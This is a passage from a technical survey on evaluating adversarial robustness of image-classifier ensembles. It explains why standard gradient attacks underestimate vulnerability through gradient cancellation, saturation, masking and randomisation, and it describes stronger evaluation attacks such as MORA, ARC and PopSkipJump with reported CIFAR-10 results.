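Rescaling the logits is not always enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined a single-network defence whose largest logit was usually near 0 and whose other logits were near −200. Dividing the logits during the attack lowered the defence's accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The defence computed its logits from the distances between the image's features and a fixed target for each class. An attack that directly minimised those distances lowered the accuracy to under 0.5%.

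Rescaling the final output of an ensemble that averages probabilities does not correct the 600-to-1 weighting either, because that weighting arises inside the average. The attacker has to work with each member's logits.

### Gradients that cancel

Suppose an image had only two pixel values and the loss gradients of two ensemble members were $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(-1,\,0.2)$. Each gradient has a length of about 1.02, but their average is $(0,\,0.2)$, about a fifth as long, because the large first components cancel. An attack that follows the average therefore changes only the second pixel value, which has little effect on either member's loss.

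More generally, if $M$ gradients have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity $c$, their average has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}} .$$

For eight gradients at right angles to one another, this is 0.35. It reaches zero at $c=-1/(M-1)$, the lowest value that all pairs can share. GAL pushes members towards this point. Kariyappa and Qureshi add a penalty to the training loss,

$$\lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla L_a,\nabla L_b)\big),$$

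and describe a cosine similarity of −1 as ideal for two members. If training minimised the penalty perfectly and the gradients were equally long, their average would vanish.

Cancellation gives an ensemble some real protection. When the members' gradients average to zero, no tiny step raises the average loss, which is what the designers of diverse ensembles want. But an attacker can take larger steps, and the members' gradients change along the way. The attacker also does not have to raise every member's loss, so an attack that treats all members alike can stall at a point where attacking only a few of them would succeed.

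*DRIFT* (2026) measured how much cancelling gradients weaken an attack in a different setting, where the target was a model that controls a robot. The attacker placed a patch in the robot's view and optimised it by summing one objective for each of several steps in the model's computation. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with three objectives, 77% with five and 14.9% with ten. A method called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes another, raised the success rate to 100% with five objectives but only to 30.9% with ten. Removing conflicts can therefore restore much of an attack's strength, but not all of it when many objectives conflict badly.

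Recent attacks computed on several image models take similar measures. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) stacks the models' gradients in a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions they share. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods lose useful information by discarding conflicting gradient components, and redirects those components instead. Both attacks are designed to produce examples that transfer to unseen models, so their success rates do not measure the strength of ensemble defences. A tester with white-box access could still use the same techniques.

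### Votes and other combining rules

A small change to a member's logits usually leaves its vote as it was, which is why the gradient of a vote is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can replace each vote with a softened version,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau),$$

which approaches the true vote as the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero. Yu and colleagues used $\tau=0.1$ in their 2022 study of ensembles. A member with a lead of 1 then behaves as if its lead were 10, and in the two-label example the weight on its gradient would drop from 0.197 to about 0.0005. Softening gives the vote a derivative but makes saturation worse, so a faithful imitation of the vote is a poor guide for the attack.

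Designers keep proposing other rules for combining members. *CEAR* (2026) takes the geometric median of the members' probabilities, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that a few distorted members cannot pull the prediction far from the majority. Because it applies the median after the softmax, an attack that differentiates through the whole ensemble must still pass its gradients through saturated probabilities. The CrossMax rule of 2024 also uses a median across members. *E-SMAD* (2026) instead averages logits to preserve differences in the members' confidence.

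### MORA, an attack that reweights the members

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, is a 2022 method that Yu and colleagues designed for ensembles with these problems. It starts from the lead of the correct label $y$ in each member,

$$k_m=z_{m,y}-\max_{i\ne y}z_{m,i},$$

and the corresponding lead $k_E$ in the ensemble's output. The ensemble errs once $k_E$ is negative. MORA combines the members' gradients as

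$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m\nabla\ell(z_m),\qquad \lambda_m=\frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a member's loss, and the weight $\lambda_m$ measures how much the ensemble's lead changes when that member's lead changes. For votes and averaged probabilities,

$$\lambda_m=\mathbf 1[k_m>0]\;\frac{s_{\hat y}\,(1+s_y-s_{\hat y})}{\tau M},\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(z_m/\tau),$$

where $\hat y$ is the member's highest-scoring wrong label. The factor $\mathbf 1[k_m>0]$ is one while the member is still right and zero afterwards, so the attack stops pushing members that it has already misled. For averaged logits, this factor is the whole weight.

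With $\tau=1$, the formula would reproduce the lopsided weights of averaged probabilities. Yu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for votes, because higher temperatures helped the attack converge. In the two-member example, a temperature of 5 reduces the leads from 8 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.2. The second member's weight is then only 1.8 times the first's, instead of nearly 600 times.

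The attack next builds a loss from the reweighted logits and the ensemble's own output $z_E$:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}\Big(\beta\,N\big(\textstyle\sum_m\lambda_m z_m\big)+(1-\beta)\,N(z_E),\;y\Big).$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $N$ divides a list of logits by its current lead, treating the divisor as a constant. This makes the lead exactly 1, which keeps the cross-entropy from saturating. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the members and the ensemble. MORA runs up to 100 steps with each of five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit and gradually shrinks. The full version then spends 100 more steps on each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 1,400.

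Reweighting works partly because an ensemble can fail while most of its members are right. With averaged logits, a few very confident members can override the rest, as in the earlier example with cat and dog. Averaging probabilities limits their influence, since no probability can go below zero, but doesn't prevent the failure. With two labels, if five members give the correct label a probability of 0.7 and three give it almost zero, the mean is about 0.44 and the ensemble chooses the wrong label. Yu and colleagues fooled eight-member ensembles by misleading as few as two members under averaged logits and three under averaged probabilities, whereas fooling a vote among eight requires misleading at least four.

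Yu and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time to see what each contributed. Against three DVERGE members with averaged probabilities and a limit of 0.01, a well-tuned gradient attack left 38.1% accuracy. Access to the members' logits reduced this to 28.5%, and reweighting then removed only another 1.6 points. Against a vote of five DVERGE members, access to the logits made no real difference, but reweighting cut accuracy from 43.9% to 34.9%. Saturation was evidently the main obstacle with averaged probabilities, while the choice of which members to concentrate on mattered more with votes.

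### Results under three combining rules

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four defences with eight members each. PGD ran for 500 steps in total, and the limits are in $L_\infty$ norm on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Defence | Combining rule | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 | MORA, 0.01 | MORA, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Vote | 12.5% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
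| ADP | Logits | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GAL | Probabilities | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| GAL | Vote | 49.6% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% |
| GAL | Logits | 53.7% | 30.9% | 30.7% | 3.4% |
| DVERGE | Probabilities | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 16.9% |
| DVERGE | Vote | 53.7% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 11.5% |
| DVERGE | Logits | 61.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 23.3% |
| TRS | Probabilities | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
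| TRS | Vote | 14.6% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| TRS | Logits | 19.2% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 1.4% |

The three rows for each defence differ only in the combining rule, so the comparison isolates its effect. AutoAttack and MORA agree to within 0.3 points when the ensembles average logits, but AutoAttack overestimates accuracy by up to 11 points when they vote. The effect is even clearer for a three-member ADP ensemble, whose published accuracy at 0.01 was 29.1% with averaged probabilities. When Yu and colleagues reproduced the evaluation with other rules, they got 41.6% for a vote and 3.4% for averaged logits. MORA reduced accuracy to less than 0.4% under all three rules.

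Changing the attack can reverse which combining rule looks more robust. Yu and colleagues tested an ensemble of three adversarially trained DVERGE members at a perturbation limit of 0.03. Under PGD, the ensemble kept 55.4% accuracy with voting and 44.7% with averaged logits. Under MORA, it kept 38.2% with voting and 42.6% with averaged logits.

Averaging logits was the most robust method for all four defences in the table, even though this method requires an attacker to mislead the fewest members. Voting was the least robust for GAL, DVERGE and TRS, likely in part because a vote ignores how strongly each member favours its chosen class, so the attacker only has to push half of the members just past their decision boundaries.

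The combining rule does not explain every gap. PGD also overestimated GAL's accuracy by 23 points with averaged logits. Most of that gap disappeared when Yu and colleagues replaced PGD's fixed step size with their shrinking one, so it was largely due to a poorly tuned attack.

With perturbations limited to 0.02, MORA reduced accuracy to 2% or less for 27 of the 36 combinations of defence, ensemble size and rule that Yu and colleagues tested. The clearest exception was DVERGE with eight members, which they attribute to its members learning from one another's adversarial examples, much as in adversarial training. At 0.03, slightly below the usual 8/255, accuracy fell below 5% for every combination. The TRS figures come from models that the researchers trained themselves because no trained ones were available, and these models labelled only about 70% of clean images correctly.

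PDD+DEG is a defence that penalises similar gradients and makes members rely on different features. On CIFAR-100, with three members, averaged probabilities and a perturbation limit of 0.01, its reported accuracy was 22.8%. Accuracy was 9.2% under AutoAttack and 0.6% under MORA. It also fell to about 0.6% when the ensemble used votes or averaged logits instead.

Yang and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that an ensemble of eight ADP models kept 4.9% accuracy under a white-box attack with a perturbation size of 0.02, but only 0.4% under a transfer attack. The same reversal had revealed gradient masking in the adversarially trained Inception v3.

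An ensemble can mask gradients even when an attack can differentiate through all of it. *Divided We Fall* (2025) proposes a defence in which a gating network sets each member's weight. It argues that masking cannot explain the defence's robustness, because the attacks differentiate through every component and accuracy falls steadily as they become stronger. Both are also true of ADP with averaged probabilities. With eight members, its accuracy under PGD fell from 9.2% at a limit of 0.01 to 3.0% at 0.02, but under MORA it was only 1.3% and 0.0%.

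### The error-correcting-code ensemble

An ensemble that Verma and Swami published in 2019 shows how ordinary programming choices can mask gradients. Each member gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the image's class belongs to a particular group, and the group is different for each member. Every class has a codeword, which lists the correct answers for that class. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the members' answers. If every pair of codewords differs in at least $\theta$ places, the ensemble can tolerate $\lfloor(\theta-1)/2\rfloor$ wrong answers. With $\theta=8$, an attacker has to change at least four answers at once, which should be difficult because the members learn different tasks.

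Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031, without adversarial training. They also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, which is impossible against a working attack because that limit lets an attacker turn every picture into the same grey square. They took the drop in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2020, because accuracy should have fallen to almost nothing.

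They found the cause in the code. A sigmoid first squeezed each member's output to between 0 and 1. The program then took the logarithm of the result and applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. If a member's output is 18, for instance, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its sigmoid to exactly 1 and computes a derivative of zero. A confident member therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, however sensitive it is to changes in the image.

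Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy with the loss of Carlini and Wagner, which compares logits directly. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, restarted each attack five times, and counted a success at any step instead of only at the last one. This brought accuracy below 5%.

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested whether the idea could work with a better design. In the original ensemble, groups of four members shared most of their layers, so one change to the shared features could alter several members' answers. With sixteen members and a perturbation limit of 0.031, the strongest $L_\infty$ attack left 1.4% accuracy when four members shared layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when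 all were independent. Ordinary ensembles of six and sixteen networks fell to almost 0%. Independence helped, but 26.4% may overstate the ensemble's robustness because Philippon and Gagné used only untargeted attacks. Targeting each wrong label was among the steps that brought the original ensemble below 5%.

Adversarial training raised the independent version's accuracy further, to between 41.6% and 44.2%, when each member trained on adversarial examples computed against itself. Training on examples computed against the whole ensemble gave only 34% to 36%. Philippon and Gagné explain that such an example has to mislead only four of the sixteen members, so the others learn little from it.

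A change meant to help an attack can weaken it instead, as one of their control experiments shows. PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the ordinary sixteen-member ensemble with 0.4% accuracy. When they removed the softmax from each member, which should have helped the attack, accuracy rose to 61.3%. The top class's lead in the sum of the sixteen members' raw logits was probably so large that the cross-entropy itself saturated. Switching to the Carlini–Wagner loss brought accuracy back to almost zero.

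Error-correcting codes still attract researchers. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), for example, proposes learning the codewords.

### Imbalanced gradients

Imbalanced gradients are a related problem inside a single loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss has two terms,

$$L_{\text{margin}}=z_{\max}-z_y,$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit of any wrong label. An attack can succeed by raising the first logit, lowering the second or both. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe what happens when one term has a much larger gradient that points in an unhelpful direction.

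In one example, an attacker can move a single input value from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2, and the classifier errs near −2. At the starting point, the wrong label's logit rises slightly as the input moves towards −2, but the correct label's logit falls steeply as it moves towards 2. The sum of the two gradients therefore leads the attack to 2, where the prediction is still correct. Following only the wrong label's gradient would have led it to −2. No gradient is missing or random, so tests for obfuscated gradients may not detect the problem.

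Their margin decomposition attack deals with this by following only one of the terms for the first 20 of 100 steps, then the full loss for the last 80. Each restart begins with the other term. Ma and colleagues tried the attack on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. On six of them, it lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best competing untargeted attack did. One network had 73.1% accuracy under PGD, 50.9% under the best competitor and 45.1% under margin decomposition.

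One common cause was label smoothing, a training technique that asks for less than full confidence in the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Ma and colleagues trained networks with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 45.3% | 44.7% |
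| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.2% | 44.5% |

Smoothing raised the PGD score in both cases without making either network more robust.

All the networks in these tests were single models, but ensembles could well have the same problem. ADP's training loss rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's combined prediction, which may flatten the logits of the wrong labels much as smoothing does. Each member also adds its own terms to the ensemble's loss, so there are more terms that can dominate one another. However, margin decomposition added little to a thorough evaluation. When Ma and colleagues built it into a set of four attacks, the result was never more than 0.4 points below AutoAttack's.

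## Why standard attacks fail on randomised ensembles

A randomised ensemble picks a member at random for each prediction, so an attacker must choose a change to the image without knowing which member will process it. A change may fool only some members and therefore succeed only some of the time. The usual attack tries to maximise the members' average loss, but the change that raises this average most may fool none of them.

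### Expected accuracy and expected loss

Suppose the ensemble draws member $m$ with probability $\alpha_m$, and that member gives an image $x'$ the label $\hat y_m(x')$. The expected accuracy on that image, whose true label is $y$, is

$$A(x')=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathbf 1[\hat y_m(x')=y].$$

With two equally likely members, $A$ can only be 0, ½ or 1. The attacker looks for the allowed image with the lowest $A$. The ensemble's worst-case accuracy is the average of these lowest values over the test set.

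This measure allows the attacker one attempt per image. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw each time, so a change that fools one of two equally likely members has a 97% chance of working at least once in five tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that randomised defences can be less secure in practice than their deterministic counterparts, and that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible.

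Like a vote, $A$ has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the usual attack runs PGD on the expected loss, $\sum_m\alpha_m L_m(x')$, where $L_m$ is the loss of member $m$. This is a case of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over the random draws of a defence. When the ensemble has only a few members, the attacker can compute the average exactly.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call this attack adaptive PGD (APGD). Elsewhere, including in AutoAttack, APGD means Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. "Expected-loss PGD" is a less confusing name for the attack described here.

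### Two members with perpendicular boundaries

A small example shows how the expected loss can mislead. An ensemble picks one of two linear classifiers, A and B, with equal probability, and each chooses between two labels. The attacker can change an input by $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$, with an $L_2$ norm of at most 1.2. The correct label leads by $1-\delta_1$ in A and by $1-\delta_2$ in B, so the two decision boundaries are perpendicular and each lies at distance 1 from the original input. A lead of $a$ gives a logistic loss of $\log(1+e^{-a})$.

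| Change | Lead in A | Lead in B | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Diagonal, (0.85, 0.85) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Straight at A, (1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |

The diagonal step has the highest expected loss of any allowed change but fools neither member. The straight step halves the accuracy. No attack can do better here, because fooling both members requires a change longer than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Running PGD for longer or restarting it would not help, since it already reaches the maximum of its objective.

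That objective suits an ensemble that averages the two logits instead of drawing a member. The averaging ensemble's lead would be $1-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$. No allowed change brings this below 0.15, so that ensemble is robust on this input.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a general version of this point for linear members. If $w_m$ is the weight vector of member $m$ and the true label $y$ is 1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is

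$$-y\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\lambda_m w_m,$$

where $\lambda_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the wrong label. Each step of expected-loss PGD is therefore identical to a PGD step against a single linear classifier with weights $\sum_m\alpha_m\lambda_m w_m$. That classifier need not be in the ensemble at all.

The members' confidence also affects the outcome. Multiplying both members' logits by ten changes no predictions, but it makes the expected loss 1.06 for the straight step and 0.20 for the diagonal step. The loss now ranks the two steps correctly, so the same decision boundaries can look robust or fragile depending on the scale of the logits.

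### The inconsistency theorem and ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, for any image that every member labels correctly, it finds an allowed change that lowers the expected accuracy whenever one exists. The change need not be the best one. By their inconsistency theorem, expected-loss PGD is not consistent.

The proof uses two equally likely linear members with opposite weight vectors, $w$ and $-w$, and the same positive bias. Moving the input far enough in one direction fools one member, and moving it far enough in the opposite direction fools the other. If the attack starts at a point where $w\cdot\delta=0$, the two gradients cancel and the attack never moves, even though the $L_2$ perturbation limit is twice what is needed to fool either member. A random start would almost never land exactly on such a point, so the theorem alone is little guide to how often the attack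 fails in practice. The perpendicular example is more worrying because the attack fails there from practically any starting point.

Their alternative, ARC (short for attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers), checks the expected accuracy itself. For linear members it works as follows:

1. Start with no change, and sort the members so that the most likely one comes first.
2. For the next member in the order, compute the distance to its boundary and the direction of the shortest path across it.
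3. Add a step in that direction to the current change, and rescale the result to the full limit. The step is long enough to fool this member whatever the current change is, provided its boundary lies within the limit.
4. Keep the new change if the expected accuracy does not rise, then go on to the next member.

In the perpendicular example, ARC first moves to (1.2, 0) and fools member A. It then tries roughly (0.23, 1.18), which fools member B but no longer fools A. Accuracy stays at 50%, the true minimum.

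ARC is provably consistent for linear members, but the proof does not cover neural networks. For networks, ARC approximates each member by a linear function around the current image and finds the nearest approximate boundary with another label. It repeats the whole pass, 20 times in the CIFAR-10 tests. Even with linear members, ARC can miss the best combination of members to fool because it handles them one at a time.

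Finding the best combination can take a lot of computation. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) reports that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proves that computing an optimal attack is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers, when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) shows that existing attacks on randomised ensembles lack at least one of two properties that a principled attack should have, and proposes a new attack with guarantees for linear members.

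### Boosted adversarial training

The main practical test of ARC was on boosted adversarial training, a defence from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). This defence trains one member with PGD, then trains a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples computed against the first. The first member is robust and the second is fragile. The fragile member resists examples made for the robust one, but PGD computed on the fragile member itself reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The sampling probabilities that looked best under expected-loss PGD chose the robust member about 90% of the time.

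Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence on four datasets, with an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). They used ResNet-18 for ImageNet and the smaller ResNet-20 for the other three.

| Dataset | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Ensemble, expected-loss PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
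| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The apparent gain of 11 to 15 points over a single network disappeared under ARC. Part of the ensemble's deficit in the last column comes from the comparison with PGD, since ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against single networks. On CIFAR-10, ARC reduced the adversarially trained network to 42.4%, less than two points above the ensemble.

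Ordinary PGD could have exposed most of the error. A tester can attack each member separately and keep, for each image, whichever change lowers the expected accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, PGD failed to fool the robust member on 45.7% of images. Fooling the fragile member on those images leaves an expected accuracy of at most 90%, and fooling the robust member on the others leaves at most 10%. The average over all images is therefore at most about 47%, far below the 61.1% measured with expected-loss PGD.

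The same calculation shows that ARC also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On SVHN, separate ARC attacks left the robust member with 49.0% accuracy and the fragile one with 0%. Combining these attacks image by image would leave the ensemble with at most 49.2%, below the 52.0% left when ARC attacked the whole ensemble.

Making expected-loss PGD more thorough did not help. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.8% with a random start and to 63.0% with ten restarts. Restarts keep the perturbation with the highest expected loss, so they raise that loss without necessarily lowering accuracy. The weights $\lambda_m$ probably contribute to the failure. A member that already misclassifies the input gives the wrong label a high probability and so has a large $\lambda_m$. The attack therefore keeps trying to raise that member's loss, although the member is already wrong.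 MORA avoids this by giving such members no weight.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, independently broke the same defence by averaging the members' probabilities, where the original attack had averaged their logits. The change lowered the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer network, from 60.72% to 37.37%. A single adversarially trained network kept 45.08% under 20 steps of PGD. Examples computed on the robust member alone reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 54.60%, so even they were more effective than the original attack on both members.

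Saturation can hinder an attack on averaged probabilities, but it may have helped this one. Once a member is clearly wrong, its gradient gets almost no weight, so the other member determines the direction. Averaging probabilities does not always work, however. In the perpendicular example, the diagonal step still scores better under such an attack, because it lowers the average probability to 0.54, while the straight step lowers it only to 0.59. Averaging logits instead of losses, which Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried, made little or no difference.

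The problem also occurs beyond pairs with one fragile member. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an ensemble that chose at random among three DVERGE members, each of which kept about 87% accuracy on adversarial examples made for another. At 8/255, expected-loss PGD reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. If each attack could fool only the member it was computed on, the expected accuracy would be about 58%. ARC's 14.9% means that a single perturbation fooled, on average, more than two and a half of the three members, despite the low transfer between them.

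A theorem in their follow-up paper explains when drawing at random can help. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each of two members. Let $P$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but never both with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a random draw beats the better member if and only if

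$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

If the condition holds, the best strategy is to draw each member half of the time, which gives a worst-case error of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. Otherwise, it is best to use one member all the time. A 90/10 split can therefore never be the unique best choice, although the evaluation of boosted adversarial training had suggested it was. An attacker can always fool the fragile member, so the two error rates are far apart, which makes the condition hard to satisfy.

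Two equally robust members fare better in theory. If an attacker can fool each of them on 55% of images, choosing between them at random could at best halve that rate to 27.5%. In practice, $P$ stays small because attacks transfer between networks. With eight independently trained robust networks, the improvement in the earlier experiments was less than 3 points under an $L_2$ limit.

### When averaging over draws is necessary

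Some defences randomise the image before a single network processes it, by rotating it or adding noise, for example. An attacker cannot list all the possible outcomes, so EOT estimates the average gradient from $k$ random draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f_{\theta_j}(x^t),y)\Big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Attacks on randomised defences can succeed without this averaging, though researchers long assumed they needed it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues switched EOT off in attacks on five published defences. They reduced the step size for three of the defences and increased the number of steps for two, and the attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. No attack needed more gradient computations than it had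 with EOT, and one needed 200 instead of 30,000. Each step uses a fresh random draw, so many small steps average over the randomness without EOT.

EOT began to help once the defence was random enough. Against a network that added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each image, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each, and 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each.

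For randomised ensembles, the need for averaging (EOT) depends on how similar the members are. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) tested an ensemble that drew at random from three undefended ResNet-18 networks. PGD without EOT reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%, as the members shared an architecture and changes computed on one tended to fool the others. They also tested an ensemble of three different architectures, lightly adversarially trained at 2/255. The same attack at 8/255 left this ensemble with 64% accuracy, although PGD on each member separately left an average of 30%. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

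EOT removes noise from the gradient but doesn't correct a misleading objective. Expected-loss PGD used exact averages in every experiment with boosted adversarial training and still failed.

Defences with enough randomness to hinder an attack face another difficulty, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with a one-dimensional model. An input comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean equal to its label, 1 or −1, and the classifier returns the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1. Retraining the classifier on the randomised inputs shifts its threshold to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. With an attack limit of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for the added number, their formulas give these figures:

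| Classifier | Correct without attack | Still correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Retrained on randomised inputs | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the defence seems to help until retraining and voting restore the clean accuracy. That column leaves out inputs the classifier got wrong before any attack, and the randomness caused many of those errors. Counted over all inputs, the randomness never helps in this model. They found the same trade-off in real networks. When they retrained an image classifier on the output of a defence with up to six random transformations, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attacks' success rate rose to nearly 100%.

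### Masked gradients combined with random draws

Randomness makes an evaluation least reliable when the ensemble's members also mask their gradients. Boytsov and colleagues placed a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, using the standard adversarial training objective, for at most one epoch with a learning rate of about one millionth. The front end barely altered the images. It was fully differentiable and had a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that usually helps gradients flow, so its design gave no reason to expect masking.

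The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. The Square attack is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The attack in the last column skips the front end when it computes gradients, which is possible because the front end barely changes images.

| Model | PGD | Square attack | PGD that skips the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
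| One ResNet-18 | 0% | 1% | – |
| One ResNet-18 with a front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random draw from three ResNet-18s | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random draw from three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD and the random draw defeats the Square attack, but neither defeats both. The random draw probably works because the Square attack compares losses from different members, so it keeps changes that appear to help only because a different member was drawn. Together, the front end and the random draw defeat both attacks while providing almost no robustness. A tester who followed the common advice to back up gradient attacks with a black-box attack would therefore have wrongly concluded that the defence was robust.

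Adversarial training further inflated the apparent robustness. With members trained at 2/255, a random ensemble of three scored 90.8% at 8/255 under AutoAttack with EOT and the Square attack, compared with 71.1% for the best entry at the time on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Adversarial examples computed on the classifiers without their front ends then reduced the ensemble's score to 18.2%.

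AutoAttack displays a warning when it detects a randomised model, but Boytsov and colleagues found the message easy to miss. AutoAttack's recommended version for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking defeats.

### Attacks that see only labels

Decision-based attacks see only the label that a model returns, so masked gradients cannot mislead them. Random labels can. HopSkipJump, an attack from 2019, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and repeats three operations:

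- a binary search along the line to the original image, which finds a point close to the decision boundary;
- a series of queries at random points around it, whose labels show which way the boundary faces;
- a step in that direction, from which the next search starts.

One wrong label can ruin the binary search, because the search then discards the half of the line that contains the boundary and never returns to it. With HopSkipJump's settings for MNIST, each search takes about 15 halvings, so if 5% of labels are wrong, the chance of at least one error is 54%.

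Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured the effect by randomly replacing labels. The figures are median distances to the decision boundary along the direction the attack found, so a smaller distance means a better attack.

| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
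| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Asking three times and taking the majority helped, but it required more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gave worse results. PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the original label at position $t$ along the line follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p(t)=\nu+(1-2\nu)\,\sigma\big(s(t-z)\big),$$

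where $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ sets the steepness and $\nu$ is the level of background noise. The attack keeps a probability distribution over these three unknowns, queries the point expected to reveal most about them, and updates the distribution after each answer. A wrong label then shifts the estimate slightly instead of cutting off half of the line.

The estimated noise also determines how many queries the attack needs to find the direction of the boundary. At a sharp boundary, the number grows as $1/(1-2\nu)^2$, so 5% noise requires 23% more queries and 10% noise requires 56% more. When the answers are nearly deterministic, the number of queries falls towards that of HopSkipJump.

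Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump on networks that used dropout (switching off units at random), added Gaussian noise to images, or randomly cropped and resized them. In each case, it found adversarial examples about as close to the original image as those HopSkipJump found on the same network without randomness. The defences increased the number of queries the attack needed, up to a million at high noise, but hardly reduced its effectiveness.

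All these tests randomised a single network. On an ensemble of separately trained members, PopSkipJump is also limited because it searches for the point where a wrong label becomes as likely as the right one. A change that fools one of three equally likely members lowers the expected accuracy to 67% but does not reach that point. Measuring the expected accuracy would therefore still require an attack that counts partial successes, as ARC does.

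## Choosing attacks that can fail for different reasons

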